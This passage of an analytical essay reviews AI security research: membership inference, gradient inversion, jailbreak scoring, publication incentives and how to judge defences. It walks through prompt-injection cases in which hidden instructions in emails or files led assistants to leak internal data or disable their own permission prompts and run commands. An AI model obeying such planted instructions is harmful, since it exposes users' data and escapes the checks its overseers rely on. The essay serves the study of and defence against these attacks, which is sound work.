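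Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack correctly identifies 10% of members and wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. If half of the records are members, as in most experiments, 99% of the flagged records are members. If one record in a hundred is a member, only half of the flagged records are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop, from near-perfect precision to substantially less, for models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). It concludes that LiRA's effectiveness "has been overstated", though the attack still ranks records usefully by risk.

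Better tests now exist. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a saved copy of a model from partway through training and compares the data the model read before that point with the data it read afterwards. The comparison is fair because both sets come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is built around OLMo 2, whose developers published all of its training data. It matches members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Word counting then did about as well as chance, as it should, scoring between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text.

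Shi and colleagues tested eighteen attacks, and the best averaged 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, did better than every more elaborate attack that needs no labelled examples, so several years of reported progress had not reliably improved on it. When the team drew the members without matching them, scores moved by up to 0.42 in either direction, which shows that an unfair test can understate an attack's performance as well as overstate it. On mathematical web pages, for instance, the plain loss attack's score rose by 0.29 while Zlib's fell by 0.31.

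For some data, though, the attacks work very well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five best attacks averaged 0.97 against the largest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 against its successor. Differences in vocabulary don't explain this, and repetition doesn't seem to either, because a related set whose members appeared only 1.5 times on average was also easier to detect than ordinary text. The general claims made in 2023 and 2024 about membership inference on language models were too strong, but a much narrower claim about certain kinds of data has held up under a careful test.

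### Gradient inversion and the batch of one

In *federated learning*, several participants train a model together without pooling their data. Each computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends only this update, often a gradient, to a central server. A *gradient inversion* attack tries to reconstruct the private data from the update. The attack is real, and for a single example it can be almost trivial. Suppose that the first layer of the network computes $z = Wx + b$ from the input $x$, and write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Then

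$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The server receives both quantities, so it can recover $x$ exactly by dividing any row of the first by the matching entry of the second, provided that entry isn't zero. If the participant averages over a batch of $B$ examples, the server receives only the mixture $\frac{1}{B}\sum_k \delta_k x_k^{\top}$, and this division no longer works.

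Attack papers have tended to choose conditions that make the attack easier. Zhang cites *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that gradient inversion attacks are often strongest under very favourable conditions, such as a batch size of one, while defences have to work in broader and more realistic settings. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) had already found that some leading attacks assumed that the server knew the private labels and certain averages that the network computes from the private batch. The attacks became much weaker without these assumptions. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gradient inversion is a limited threat to practical systems.

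However, it would be risky to rely on batch size alone for protection, or to dismiss gradient inversion because it needs a batch of one. The 2021 study that exposed the strong assumptions also warned that batches smaller than 32 were unsafe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defences in place. *SPEAR* (2024) reconstructed batches of up to about 25 images exactly, in around a minute per batch, using only what a server receives when it follows the rules. It separates the images by using the low rank of a small batch's gradient, which is at most the number of examples. This isn't a general break, because the method works on fully connected networks and the effort grows exponentially with the batch size.

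A dishonest server can also tamper with the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a lightweight way to detect this and argues that, with such detection, the attacks don't seriously threaten practical systems. That argument is a defence result, and the record of such results suggests waiting until somebody has tried to evade the detector before accepting it.

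### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

A jailbreak result can be wrong because of how researchers count successes. Some early scoring methods mainly measured whether the model had refused. Under these methods, a model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb but then writes vague nonsense counts as jailbroken.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested a published claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The answers they got were much less useful than that figure suggested. They then built a scoring method that also measures how specific and convincing an answer is, and found that earlier scoring methods had often overstated how well jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks that were good at getting past a refusal also tended to make the model less competent. They showed this partly by adding the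 jailbreaks to requests for a model that had no safety training and would answer anything, and its answers got worse.

The Bayesian argument for trusting attack results assumed that a careful tester rarely reports a false break. That assumption is doubtful for attacks such as membership inference and carelessly scored jailbreaks. Their headline numbers depend on choices the researchers made about the test, so they need the same scrutiny as the results in a defence paper.

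### From a paper result to a real attack

An attack can be sound and still never harm anyone. Three theoretical attacks have long enough histories to compare: one on the cryptographic function SHA-1, adversarial examples, and prompt injection.

SHA-1 turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on such fingerprints, so a *collision*, two different files with the same fingerprint, could let someone move a signature from a harmless file to a harmful one. Finding a collision by brute force takes about $2^{80}$ operations. In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed fewer than $2^{69}$, about 2,000 times less work. That was still too much to carry out, so the attack on the full function was still theoretical. In 2017 researchers at CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Google produced two different PDF files with the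 same SHA-1 fingerprint, after roughly $2^{63}$ operations.

Those who believed the 2005 result had twelve years to prepare, and many did. In 2006, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures after 2010. Browser makers moved more slowly, but Google's Chrome had stopped accepting public website certificates that relied on SHA-1 a few weeks before the collision appeared. MD5, an older function of the same type, shows the danger of waiting. Some systems kept using MD5 after researchers published collisions for it in 2004, and in 2012 investigators discovered that espionage software called Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as software signed by Microsoft.

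Researchers who studied adversarial examples were right that people would try to fool classifiers, but their published attacks were a poor guide to the methods people would use. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial machine-learning detector. The criminals used simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, and the researchers found no sign of any published attack method. They can't rule out that a more sophisticated page went unnoticed, but the criminals had no obvious need for one. A defence against tiny changes to pixels may not help against a cropped logo.

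*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) notes that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks marked none of them as having happened in real life, and that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems documented no practical ones "in the wild". Yet in 2016 Twitter users had poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, teaching it to write racist messages just by talking to it. As with the phishing pages, the attackers succeeded without using the methods in the literature.

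Prompt injection went from demonstration to product vulnerability within about three years. In 2022, people began showing publicly that a user could override a language model's instructions by typing new ones. In early 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues, described the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read web pages that an attacker had prepared. Because Bing Chat was a real product, the gap between demonstration and practical attack was much smaller than with SHA-1.

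Official vulnerability records followed as companies connected models to private data and gave them tools:

- In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security, who called it EchoLeak, had found that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything.
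- In August 2025 Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, which affected GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Instructions hidden in material that the assistant read could make it change a settings file so that it no longer asked the user for permission, and then run commands on the user's computer.

Such a record shows that an attack works on a product people use, which most attack papers don't show, but not that anyone has been harmed by it. Microsoft said it knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, a flaw it fixed on its own servers. The underlying weakness remains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the data they read.

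The access an attacker needs explains much of the difference between prompt injection and adversarial images. An attacker who uses gradients to alter an image needs the model or a good substitute for it, and often has an easier way to reach the same goal. For prompt injection, the attacker only has to send an email or publish a web page that an assistant will read, and can write the instructions in plain English.

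### Practitioners who wait for a demonstration

People who run AI systems seem slower than researchers to believe attack results. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in eleven industries, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They also cite surveys from 2021 and 2022 as showing that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. These figures predate the spread of language-model assistants, so awareness of prompt injection may well be higher now. They also don't distinguish companies that doubt the attacks from companies that haven't heard of them.

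Indifference can be a sensible decision, and Raff and colleagues give a simple model of when it is. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a company loses by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model and never fool the robust one, which still makes its usual mistakes. If every error costs the same, the two models do equally well when

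$$Ap = z$$

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, making it robust is worthwhile only if this lowers its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust image classifiers that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate. With a loss that large, attackers would have to supply 8% of all inputs before the robust model became the better choice, even ignoring the extra cost of training it.

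The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If an error caused by an attacker costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary one, the same model gives a break-even point of

$$p = \frac{z}{r(A - z) + z}$$

For $r = 100$ and the same loss of accuracy, attackers need to supply only about 0.09% of inputs. A fraudulent loan whose money vanishes abroad could easily be that much worse than an ordinary bad loan. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect most companies to do better by changing the system around the model than by making the model robust.

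Computer security has a slogan for people who report dangers without evidence, which put politely is "show a working exploit or go away". Its defenders argue that a demonstration reveals how hard an attack is, which is often missing from an argument on paper. They point to two hardware flaws. Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Many practitioners weren't very worried about it, since the demonstrations were slow and hard to carry out reliably. Meltdown exploits the way processors run instructions early. Its demonstrations read passwords out of another program's memory, and people took it seriously at once.

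The slogan also protects against a bias in how people remember warnings. People praise the foresight of someone who predicted a danger that arrived, but few remember a mistaken prediction a few years later. Whoever dismissed the mistaken prediction gets no credit, because the dismissal now seems obvious. A field that rewards warnings this way will produce too many of them.

But security engineers don't follow the slogan consistently, and they are right not to. When Mozilla's developers find a Firefox crash that corrupts memory, they treat it as a security flaw and fix it before anyone has written an exploit. They state in their advisories that they presume some of these bugs could be exploited with enough effort. They can presume this because attackers have turned many similar crashes into working attacks. Demanding a demonstration makes more sense when nobody has yet used that kind of weakness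 to cause the harm in question.

### When early belief paid off

Believing the SHA-1 attack early was clearly right. The 2005 paper estimated how much computation a collision would take, and anyone could compare that estimate with the growth of computing power. Cryptographers could check the method on paper and on shortened versions of the function. The main uncertainty left was whether anyone would improve the method or buy enough computers to run it. Replacing SHA-1 took years, so those who waited for a collision would have started too late.

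Taking prompt injection seriously before it had victims proved right for a different reason. There was no calculation to check, but outsiders had everything they needed to carry out the attack, and companies were about to give the vulnerable models access to email and files. The demonstrations of 2022 did little damage because models could do little at the time. Someone who asked what would happen once an assistant could read private messages and send data elsewhere could have foreseen something like EchoLeak. This is the strongest case against waiting for victims, because the harm grew as companies gave models more access, a design decision they could still have made differently.

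Believing in image-style adversarial examples has been much less useful so far, at least for companies that might have bought protection against them. The attack was real and easy to reproduce, but attackers had simpler options, and robustness was expensive. Gradient inversion is somewhere in between. Its practical reach is still limited, although *SPEAR* removed one of the limits. Participants who can use larger batches and keep their batch averages private have little reason not to.

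In deciding whether to act on a published attack, the harm that acting would do matters as much as the probability that the attack will become real. Membership inference on language models turned out to be weaker than its early papers claimed, yet a developer who believed those papers and removed duplicate documents from the training data would have lost little. Duan and colleagues found that deduplication makes the attacks less successful, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that standard measures against overfitting give strong protection without reducing accuracy. A hospital might have lost much more if it had refused to train a useful diagnostic model because of the same papers, which reported a result that word counting could beat.

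## What publication rewards do to the choice of research

Zhang argues that AI security is much better at finding weaknesses than at repairing them because it rewards people more for finding them. Zhang sees the rush of membership inference attacks on language models as a symptom of this. The argument rests partly on an account of what authors and reviewers stand to gain and partly on counts of published papers, which are the weaker support.

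### Counting attack and defence papers

Zhang's May 2026 position paper classifies the works cited in 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers on AI security and privacy as attack, defence or other. Zhang labelled them by hand from their titles and the surveys' descriptions, and read the abstract when those left doubt. Excluding duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Eykholt and colleagues had earlier made a smaller count of papers on evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a trained model. In 2023, two leading security conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, accepted 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion.

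The figure of 1.24 depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Zhang lists the counts for each survey, and adding them up in different ways gives quite different answers:

| What goes into the count | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 surveys, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 surveys, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
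| Without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the survey of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of these two | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

All rows but the first include duplicates. The survey of black-box attacks alone contributes 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The size of the imbalance varies between surveys, but twelve of the 16 cite more attacks than defences (the paper's text gives the count as eleven, but its table shows twelve). The median survey cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper.

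The average of 2.15 is too high as a summary of the other surveys, because averaging ratios inflates the result for whichever side is the numerator. A survey that cites four attacks per defence and one that cites four defences per attack balance each other, but their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average more than 2. Pooling the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also lists a survey of machine unlearning, with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, but gives no ratio for it. Including it would lower the pooled ratio to 1.45.

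Some labels are debatable too. Zhang counts techniques for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but a person who uses them to avoid surveillance would call them protection. Swapping the attack and defence labels for the survey on that subject lowers the ratio for all 16 surveys from 1.40 to 1.26.

The most interesting part of Zhang's data is the split by conference:

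| Kind of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE Security and Privacy 3.00, NDSS 2.33, ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

Zhang infers that security conferences have a publication culture that favours attacks. That may be right, since all four conferences lean towards attacks. But the survey of certified robustness could account for much of the contrast with AI conferences, because work on mathematical guarantees fits naturally at a conference like ICML. If 100 of the survey's 162 defence papers appeared at AI conferences, leaving it out would raise those conferences' overall ratio of attack to defence papers from 1.12 to 1.6 or 1.7. The ratios for ECCV and ICCV are so round that each may be based on a single defence paper.

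These figures don't show how reviewers treat the papers they receive. Suppose the two conferences in Eykholt's count received 105 attack papers and 20 defence papers on evasion and accepted a fifth of each. They would publish 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers. They would publish the same numbers if they received 60 of each and accepted 35% of the attack papers but only about 7% of the defence papers. The same result could therefore come from researchers preferring to write attack papers or from reviewers preferring to accept them. Distinguishing these explanations requires submission numbers, which neither count includes. A count of papers also doesn't measure belief, since a reader can doubt every published attack.

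Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that between 50 and 100 defences against adversarial examples were submitted to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Though partial, this figure shows that many people were still writing defence papers for these conferences, whatever the rewards were.

### What reviewers look for

*Flawed, but like democracy we don’t have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people who had served on the committees that choose papers for top security conferences. When asked how they evaluate a paper, 19 mentioned novelty, 9 correctness and 3 practicality. One of them gave a new attack as an example of novelty. The question was open-ended, so reviewers who didn't mention correctness may have taken it for granted.

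An attack paper can easily be novel in several ways. Zhang points out that researchers can apply a known technique to a new target, or show that an existing system fails under a threat model nobody has tried, and that every newly released language model is a new target. A defence that improves steadily on an older one looks less original. The reasons for rejection that the interviewees gave included "incremental papers" and "trivial advancement", which would cover much useful security work.

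The same 21 people named 16 criteria for judging a paper and 52 "red flags" that could get one rejected, and they described the red flags much more concretely. One said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject. A defence paper gives such a reviewer more possible reasons, because it has to cover several attacks and models and show that the defence doesn't reduce accuracy or speed too much. A reviewer can also ask whether the defence interferes with other defences. Zhang cites a survey by Duddu and colleagues on this problem, in which a gain in robustness can come with a loss of privacy.

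But two of the red flags are a lack of real-world applicability and tests under conveniently chosen conditions. Reviewers who took these seriously would reject the hospital-records attack and many like it. The interviews, held between November 2019 and March 2020, concerned security papers in general, and only two of the interviewees listed AI security or machine learning among their interests. The interviews support the claim that reviewers prize novelty. Zhang infers that this makes reviewers kinder to attacks on AI systems, but the reviewers didn't say so themselves.

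Six interviewees also complained that decisions on middling papers are close to random, and some said that authors exploit this by resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged until it is accepted. If each of the four top security conferences accepted a fifth of its papers at random, a paper sent to all four in turn would have a 59% chance of getting into one of them ($1 - 0.8^4$). An author with a month to spare might therefore improve the odds of publication more by resubmitting than by running another test.

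### Breaking one's own defence

In his 2020 essay, Carlini describes a researcher who has spent six months building a defence and now has to test it. If the researcher tries hard and breaks it, there is no paper, because conferences rarely publish negative results, whereas trying less hard and failing to break it leads to a paper. Carlini doesn't think anyone sets out to run a bad test, but good tests take time, and it is hard to find time for work that, if it succeeds, will show that the last six months were wasted.

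To illustrate how strong this pressure can be, suppose that 100 teams each build a defence and that 20 of the defences are sound. Teams that find a flaw in their defence drop the project, and the rest submit papers.

| How the teams test | Flawed defences they discover, out of 80 | Papers they submit | Share of those papers with a sound defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly (finding 20% of flaws) | 16 | 84 | 24% |
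| Strongly (finding 90% of flaws) | 72 | 28 | 71% |

Strong testing makes the literature far more trustworthy, but it cuts a team's chance of having anything to submit from 84% to 28%. A team that tests strongly also competes for publication with teams that tested weakly and can report equally good results. Reviewers could correct for this if they reliably recognised weak tests. Carlini doubts that they can, because there are so few experts and so many submissions that some defences are bound to be reviewed only by people who have never tried to break one.

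People who write attack papers face the same pressure at a different point. Self-interest encourages thoroughness while they are looking for a break, because a longer search is more likely to end in a paper, but discourages it once the attack seems to work. A team with a membership inference attack that scores 0.74 can only lose by checking whether word counting would score 0.99. A team whose attack assumes access to a hospital's logs gains nothing by finding out whether a nurse could get them. The incentive that Carlini describes is therefore a reason to distrust untested attack and defence claims, unless they are as easy to check as an altered image.

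### Defences that claim too much or too little

Carlini also complained in 2020 that the only way to get a defence accepted was to claim that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that defended against a more limited attacker and were never accepted. But he thought that basically any paper claiming strong results under all threat models was wrong. If he was right on both points, conferences were rejecting the claims most likely to be true, and researchers who wanted to publish had to claim more than their defences could do.

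The computer scientist Simha Sethumadhavan describes a similar attitude in an essay for the blog Computer Architecture Today. He invents an all-powerful reviewer, "Rev. B", who thinks a defence is useless unless it stops the strongest attackers, and who rejects any defence with a weakness. Sethumadhavan replies that people build houses to keep out petty thieves, not to survive a nuclear attack. He wants reviewers to ask whether a defence beats the best existing one, just as people compare a more energy-efficient chip with the best existing chip rather than the theoretical optimum. Rev. B also rejects anything that raises false alarms, although credit-card fraud detection and spam filters regularly raise them and are still worth having.

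Sethumadhavan admits that Rev. B is a caricature. After more than ten years on nearly twenty programme committees, he had occasionally seen traces of such a reviewer but never the complete version. His essay also isn't about AI, and one of its arguments applies poorly there. He argues that a defence against simple attacks keeps its value after somebody invents a better attack, because advanced attacks take a lot of engineering and the simple ones therefore persist. He makes an exception for an advanced attack that someone can automate and use against a large class of systems. Many attacks on AI models come close to that exception, since they are programs or prompts that other people can copy.

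Reviewers haven't always been as strict as Rev. B. IEEE Security and Privacy accepted Sabre in 2024, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all passed peer review. Reviewers who demand near-perfect results may be especially likely to accept papers whose results are too good to be true.

### Cost, secrecy and standing

Attacks often take fewer resources to develop than defences. Zhang illustrates this with a survey by Horváth and colleagues of attacks that steal a neural network through physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. A university laboratory can carry out such an attack with fairly accessible measuring equipment, but preventing it may mean redesigning the chip, which a doctoral student can't do for a thesis. Academics would therefore probably write more attack papers than defence papers even if reviewers treated both identically.

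Companies build protections but have little reason to describe them. In a survey of how people steal models that run on users' own devices, Nayan and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of theft. Such solutions may not exist, or they may be known only inside the companies. In either case, an outsider who reads about the attack finds no published defence, so the danger looks greater than it is if a private one exists.

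Zhang also suspects that attack papers have more prestige. People remember an attack as a discovery about how a system fails, even after the particular exploit has stopped working, but treat a defence as a temporary repair. This is plausible, but Zhang offers little direct evidence for it. One small hint is that 18% of the attack citations in the 16 surveys were duplicates, compared with 8% of the defence citations. Attack papers might recur because they are more famous, or because several surveys cover overlapping kinds of attack.

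A psychology experiment suggests why breaking a defence might impress people. According to The Dish (2014), Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two book reviews by the same critic, each edited into a positive and a negative version, with the critic's name removed. The students judged the writer of the negative versions to be more intelligent and competent, but less kind. Amabile published the result in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel", and the part of its abstract reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?* mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results. She did not test security reviewers, and the comparison is imperfect because breaking a respected defence demonstrates skill, whereas a negative book review takes no more skill than a positive one.

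Rewards alone don't easily explain the career of the best-known breaker of defences. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he does it mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but also because he thinks the work is important. He reckons he has co-authored more attacks on adversarial-example defences than everyone else combined. If breaking defences were an easy route to prestige, he should have had more competition. Breaking defences can also make enemies. He wrote the essay in response to public criticism from Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor whose group had built several of the defences he broke.

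Carlini's experience is compatible with Zhang's counts because there are two kinds of attack paper. Some find a new way for an undefended system to fail, and others test a claim that a system is protected. Zhang's explanations fit the first kind best, since new targets keep arriving and each failure counts as a new result. Testing a defence takes weeks of work on another team's code and will probably show only that one more defence doesn't work. A field could therefore have too many attack papers overall and still have too few that test defences.

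### Work that the rewards leave undone

Some of the most useful defences would be hard to publish as research. Eykholt and colleagues give an example from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, used the outputs to train a copy of the model, and used the copy to design messages that got past the original. Removing the outputs from the headers is an obvious countermeasure and would make this attack much harder, but a conference that looks for novelty would have no reason to publish it. The same conference might accept a new algorithm for making the spam model robust.

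In another case from the catalogue, two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike images. They fed the images to a facial recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its own camera, and so created false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. They could apparently try as often as they liked without penalty. Limiting attempts, or checking that pictures really came from the camera, would have addressed the weakness directly. Eykholt's team found that in the cases where a model answered queries from outsiders, nobody seemed to have discussed ordinary measures such as monitoring and logging.

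There is some evidence that the researchers care about protection. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 91 papers on attacks and robustness from NeurIPS 2020, which required authors to describe the social effects of their work. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated making systems robust as a goal in itself. In 38 the authors cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, in only 8 they rejected that view, and in most of the rest they took no position. Statements written for a conference are weak evidence of what people value, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions. But they fit Zhang's finding that NeurIPS publishes slightly more defences than attacks, and they count against the idea that the whole field prefers attack.

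The paper itself makes the opposite complaint to Zhang's, arguing that researchers are so attached to robustness that they neglect attacks that could protect people from AI systems, for instance by defeating facial recognition. Whether the field neglects defence therefore depends partly on whether defence means protecting AI systems or protecting people from them.

### Would more defence papers help?

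Zhang wants the field to reward defence research more but does not want fewer attack papers, and leaves open how the rewards should change. The position paper discusses two objections at some length.

One is that researchers have to map the threats before they can defend against them, so a young field ought to produce more attacks. Zhang replies that people have been mapping adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft for years, and that the gap between attack and defence papers grew as the field matured. In the surveys it opens around 2016 and is widest in 2021. (It narrows after 2022, but Zhang attributes that to the time surveys take to catch up.)

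This reply works better for adversarial images than for membership inference on language models. By 2024 there were many membership inference attacks, but the map of the area was badly wrong, and the papers that corrected it were also about attacks. Zhang concedes that Du and colleagues made a similar correction for gradient inversion by showing it was less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested. New products also mean that the area has to be mapped again, as happened with prompt injection when assistants began to read email. In an established area, the least useful contribution is another attack tested under the usual favourable conditions.

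Attack papers can also improve security directly. Carlini's team found that for under $100 they could buy expired web domains that had once hosted pictures in public training collections. The collections still pointed to those addresses, so whoever owned the domains could add malicious pictures to the next model's training data. Before the attack became public, the team told the people who maintained the collections, and they added checks that the pictures hadn't changed. Zhang classifies papers by their main contribution, so this would presumably count as an attack paper, although it led to a working defence.

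The other objection is that good defences already exist but are hard to use. They slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and more papers wouldn't change that. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the proposal to cover deployment, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang still wants more public research, because outsiders can't check or build on the protections that work if they remain private. That seems a fair answer, though "reward defence research" now means much more than accepting more defence papers.

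A more serious difficulty is that rewarding defence papers might mainly produce more broken defences. If twice as many teams entered the invented example above and tested as weakly as before, they would submit 168 papers, 128 of them with flawed defences. How teams test would matter more than how many there are. Carlini would rather see authors do something incremental well than submit a groundbreaking result that is clearly wrong. He wants conferences to accept defences with narrower claims, but says he doesn't have a solution.

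Eykholt and colleagues want the community to agree on formal threat models and acceptable tests, and they recommend that attack papers give some indication of what an attacker would really need. They also want imperfect defences published if their authors have tested them against realistic threats, so that others can improve them. Their example is AI-Guardian, a flawed defence that appeared in 2023. The people who broke it worked with its authors to identify the problems, and the defence improved as a result. This is one encouraging case, and it depended on an outsider being willing to spend time breaking the defence.

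Changes to reviewing at top security conferences may already help. These conferences have introduced several submission deadlines a year and let reviewers ask for a revision instead of rejecting a paper outright. A reviewer who suspects that a defence's tests were too weak can now ask for a test against a stronger attack and wait for the result. Some of the people Soneji and colleagues interviewed thought the new system made reviews more constructive and papers better, while six said it increased their workload. The interviews did not measure the effect on defence papers in particular, and more time won't help if the reviewer has no specific test to suggest.

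Soneji's team also suggest that conferences train new reviewers on probation, with experienced colleagues checking their reviews. In AI security this might help more than a quota for defence papers, because reviewers who can recognise a bad test are scarce. But the training would take years, and the few experts who could provide it already have too many papers to review.

### Choosing a different problem

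In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, not to choose a problem that includes the whole problem of adversarial examples. If they do, he said, "you're going to lose". His field had made limited progress with image classifiers in ten years, and he expected the worst-case version of alignment to be harder.

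Part of his reason is that image classification has a clearly defined goal, which is to give the right label. Nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, an attack program would need a smooth measure of how close it was to succeeding. It would also have to search through words, which it can't adjust by tiny amounts as it can pixels. Researchers get round this by optimising for a reply that begins by agreeing to help. If that attack fails, another wording might still work.

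Carlini was asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from. He agreed that it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. He can find out in two days whether an image defence works, but he thought no one could do the same for a language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) similarly argues that attacks on language models increasingly depend on human ingenuity, so defenders can't search for strong adaptive attacks automatically. The large automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran later that year make this a little too pessimistic, although human competitors still solved scenarios that the automated search attack could not.

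Carlini told his audience that there are many ways to choose a problem that avoids adversarial examples, but he didn't list any. CaMeL, which plans before it reads anything untrusted, and the program that checks replies for known secrets may be examples of what he meant. In both cases the designers gave up on making the model reliable against every input and used the software around it to provide a more limited guarantee.

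The drawback of this advice is that attackers can use prompt injection whether or not researchers study it. A company whose assistant reads email and decides what to do still needs protection. If researchers avoid the problem because it is risky for their careers, they leave it to companies that may not publish what they find.

A researcher worried only about accidents, not attackers, can sometimes make progress without solving the problem that Carlini's field couldn't. Carlini also uses adversarial tests to rule out accidents, since a model that nobody can push into deceiving its user won't do it by chance either. But a model that a determined expert can push into deception after a thousand attempts may never deceive anyone in ordinary use.

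## How to judge a claimed defence

A sceptical reader should first ask whom the defence has to stop, because a defence that fails against experts may still prevent accidents. Many weak claims fail on this question or the next one, and both can be answered in a few minutes of reading.

### What to ask of a defence

The threat model should specify what attackers can see, what they can change and how often they may try. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the probabilities behind a model's answers and those who see only the finished answers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated test of defences against prompt injection, gives a clear example of a threat model. Its attacker can write something that an AI agent will read, such as a hotel review, and can keep submitting new versions, but learns only whether each version worked. The attacker doesn't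 know which defence the agent has or what the agent's user will ask for.

The claim should be no broader than the threat model and the tests. Carlini's example of a good claim is that a classifier of handwritten digits is 95% accurate when an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. An attack within that limit that pushed accuracy below 95% would refute it. "Stops prompt injection" is too broad a claim for a defence that has been tested against only one collection of attacks on one set of tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to the documents that the agent reads. When the filter PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time if the request spelled everything out, and 54.2% if the user told the agent, in effect, to do whatever the document said. Only 24 test cases were of the vaguer kind, so 54.2% is a rough figure. A filter that looks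 for instructions can't easily tell an attack from legitimate content when the user has asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

Next, readers should look for tests by attackers who knew how the defence worked and wanted to break it. They should ask who the attackers were, how many attempts they made and what they stood to gain from a success. If the defence is for a language model, some of the attackers should be human, though Nasr and colleagues note that large human tests are expensive and that testers vary in skill.

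The tests should also cover different kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of two automated searches. One reused what had already worked and succeeded 45.5% of the time. The other kept exploring and succeeded 40.0% of the time, but it found 81 distinct vulnerabilities instead of 24. Judging by success rate alone would have favoured the search that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

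Many warning signs of a faulty test follow from one rule. An attacker with more knowledge, time or freedom can always ignore the extra, so their best attack can't be worse than the best attack of somebody with less. If every input in $A$ is also in $A'$, then

$$\max_{x' \in A'} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in A} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

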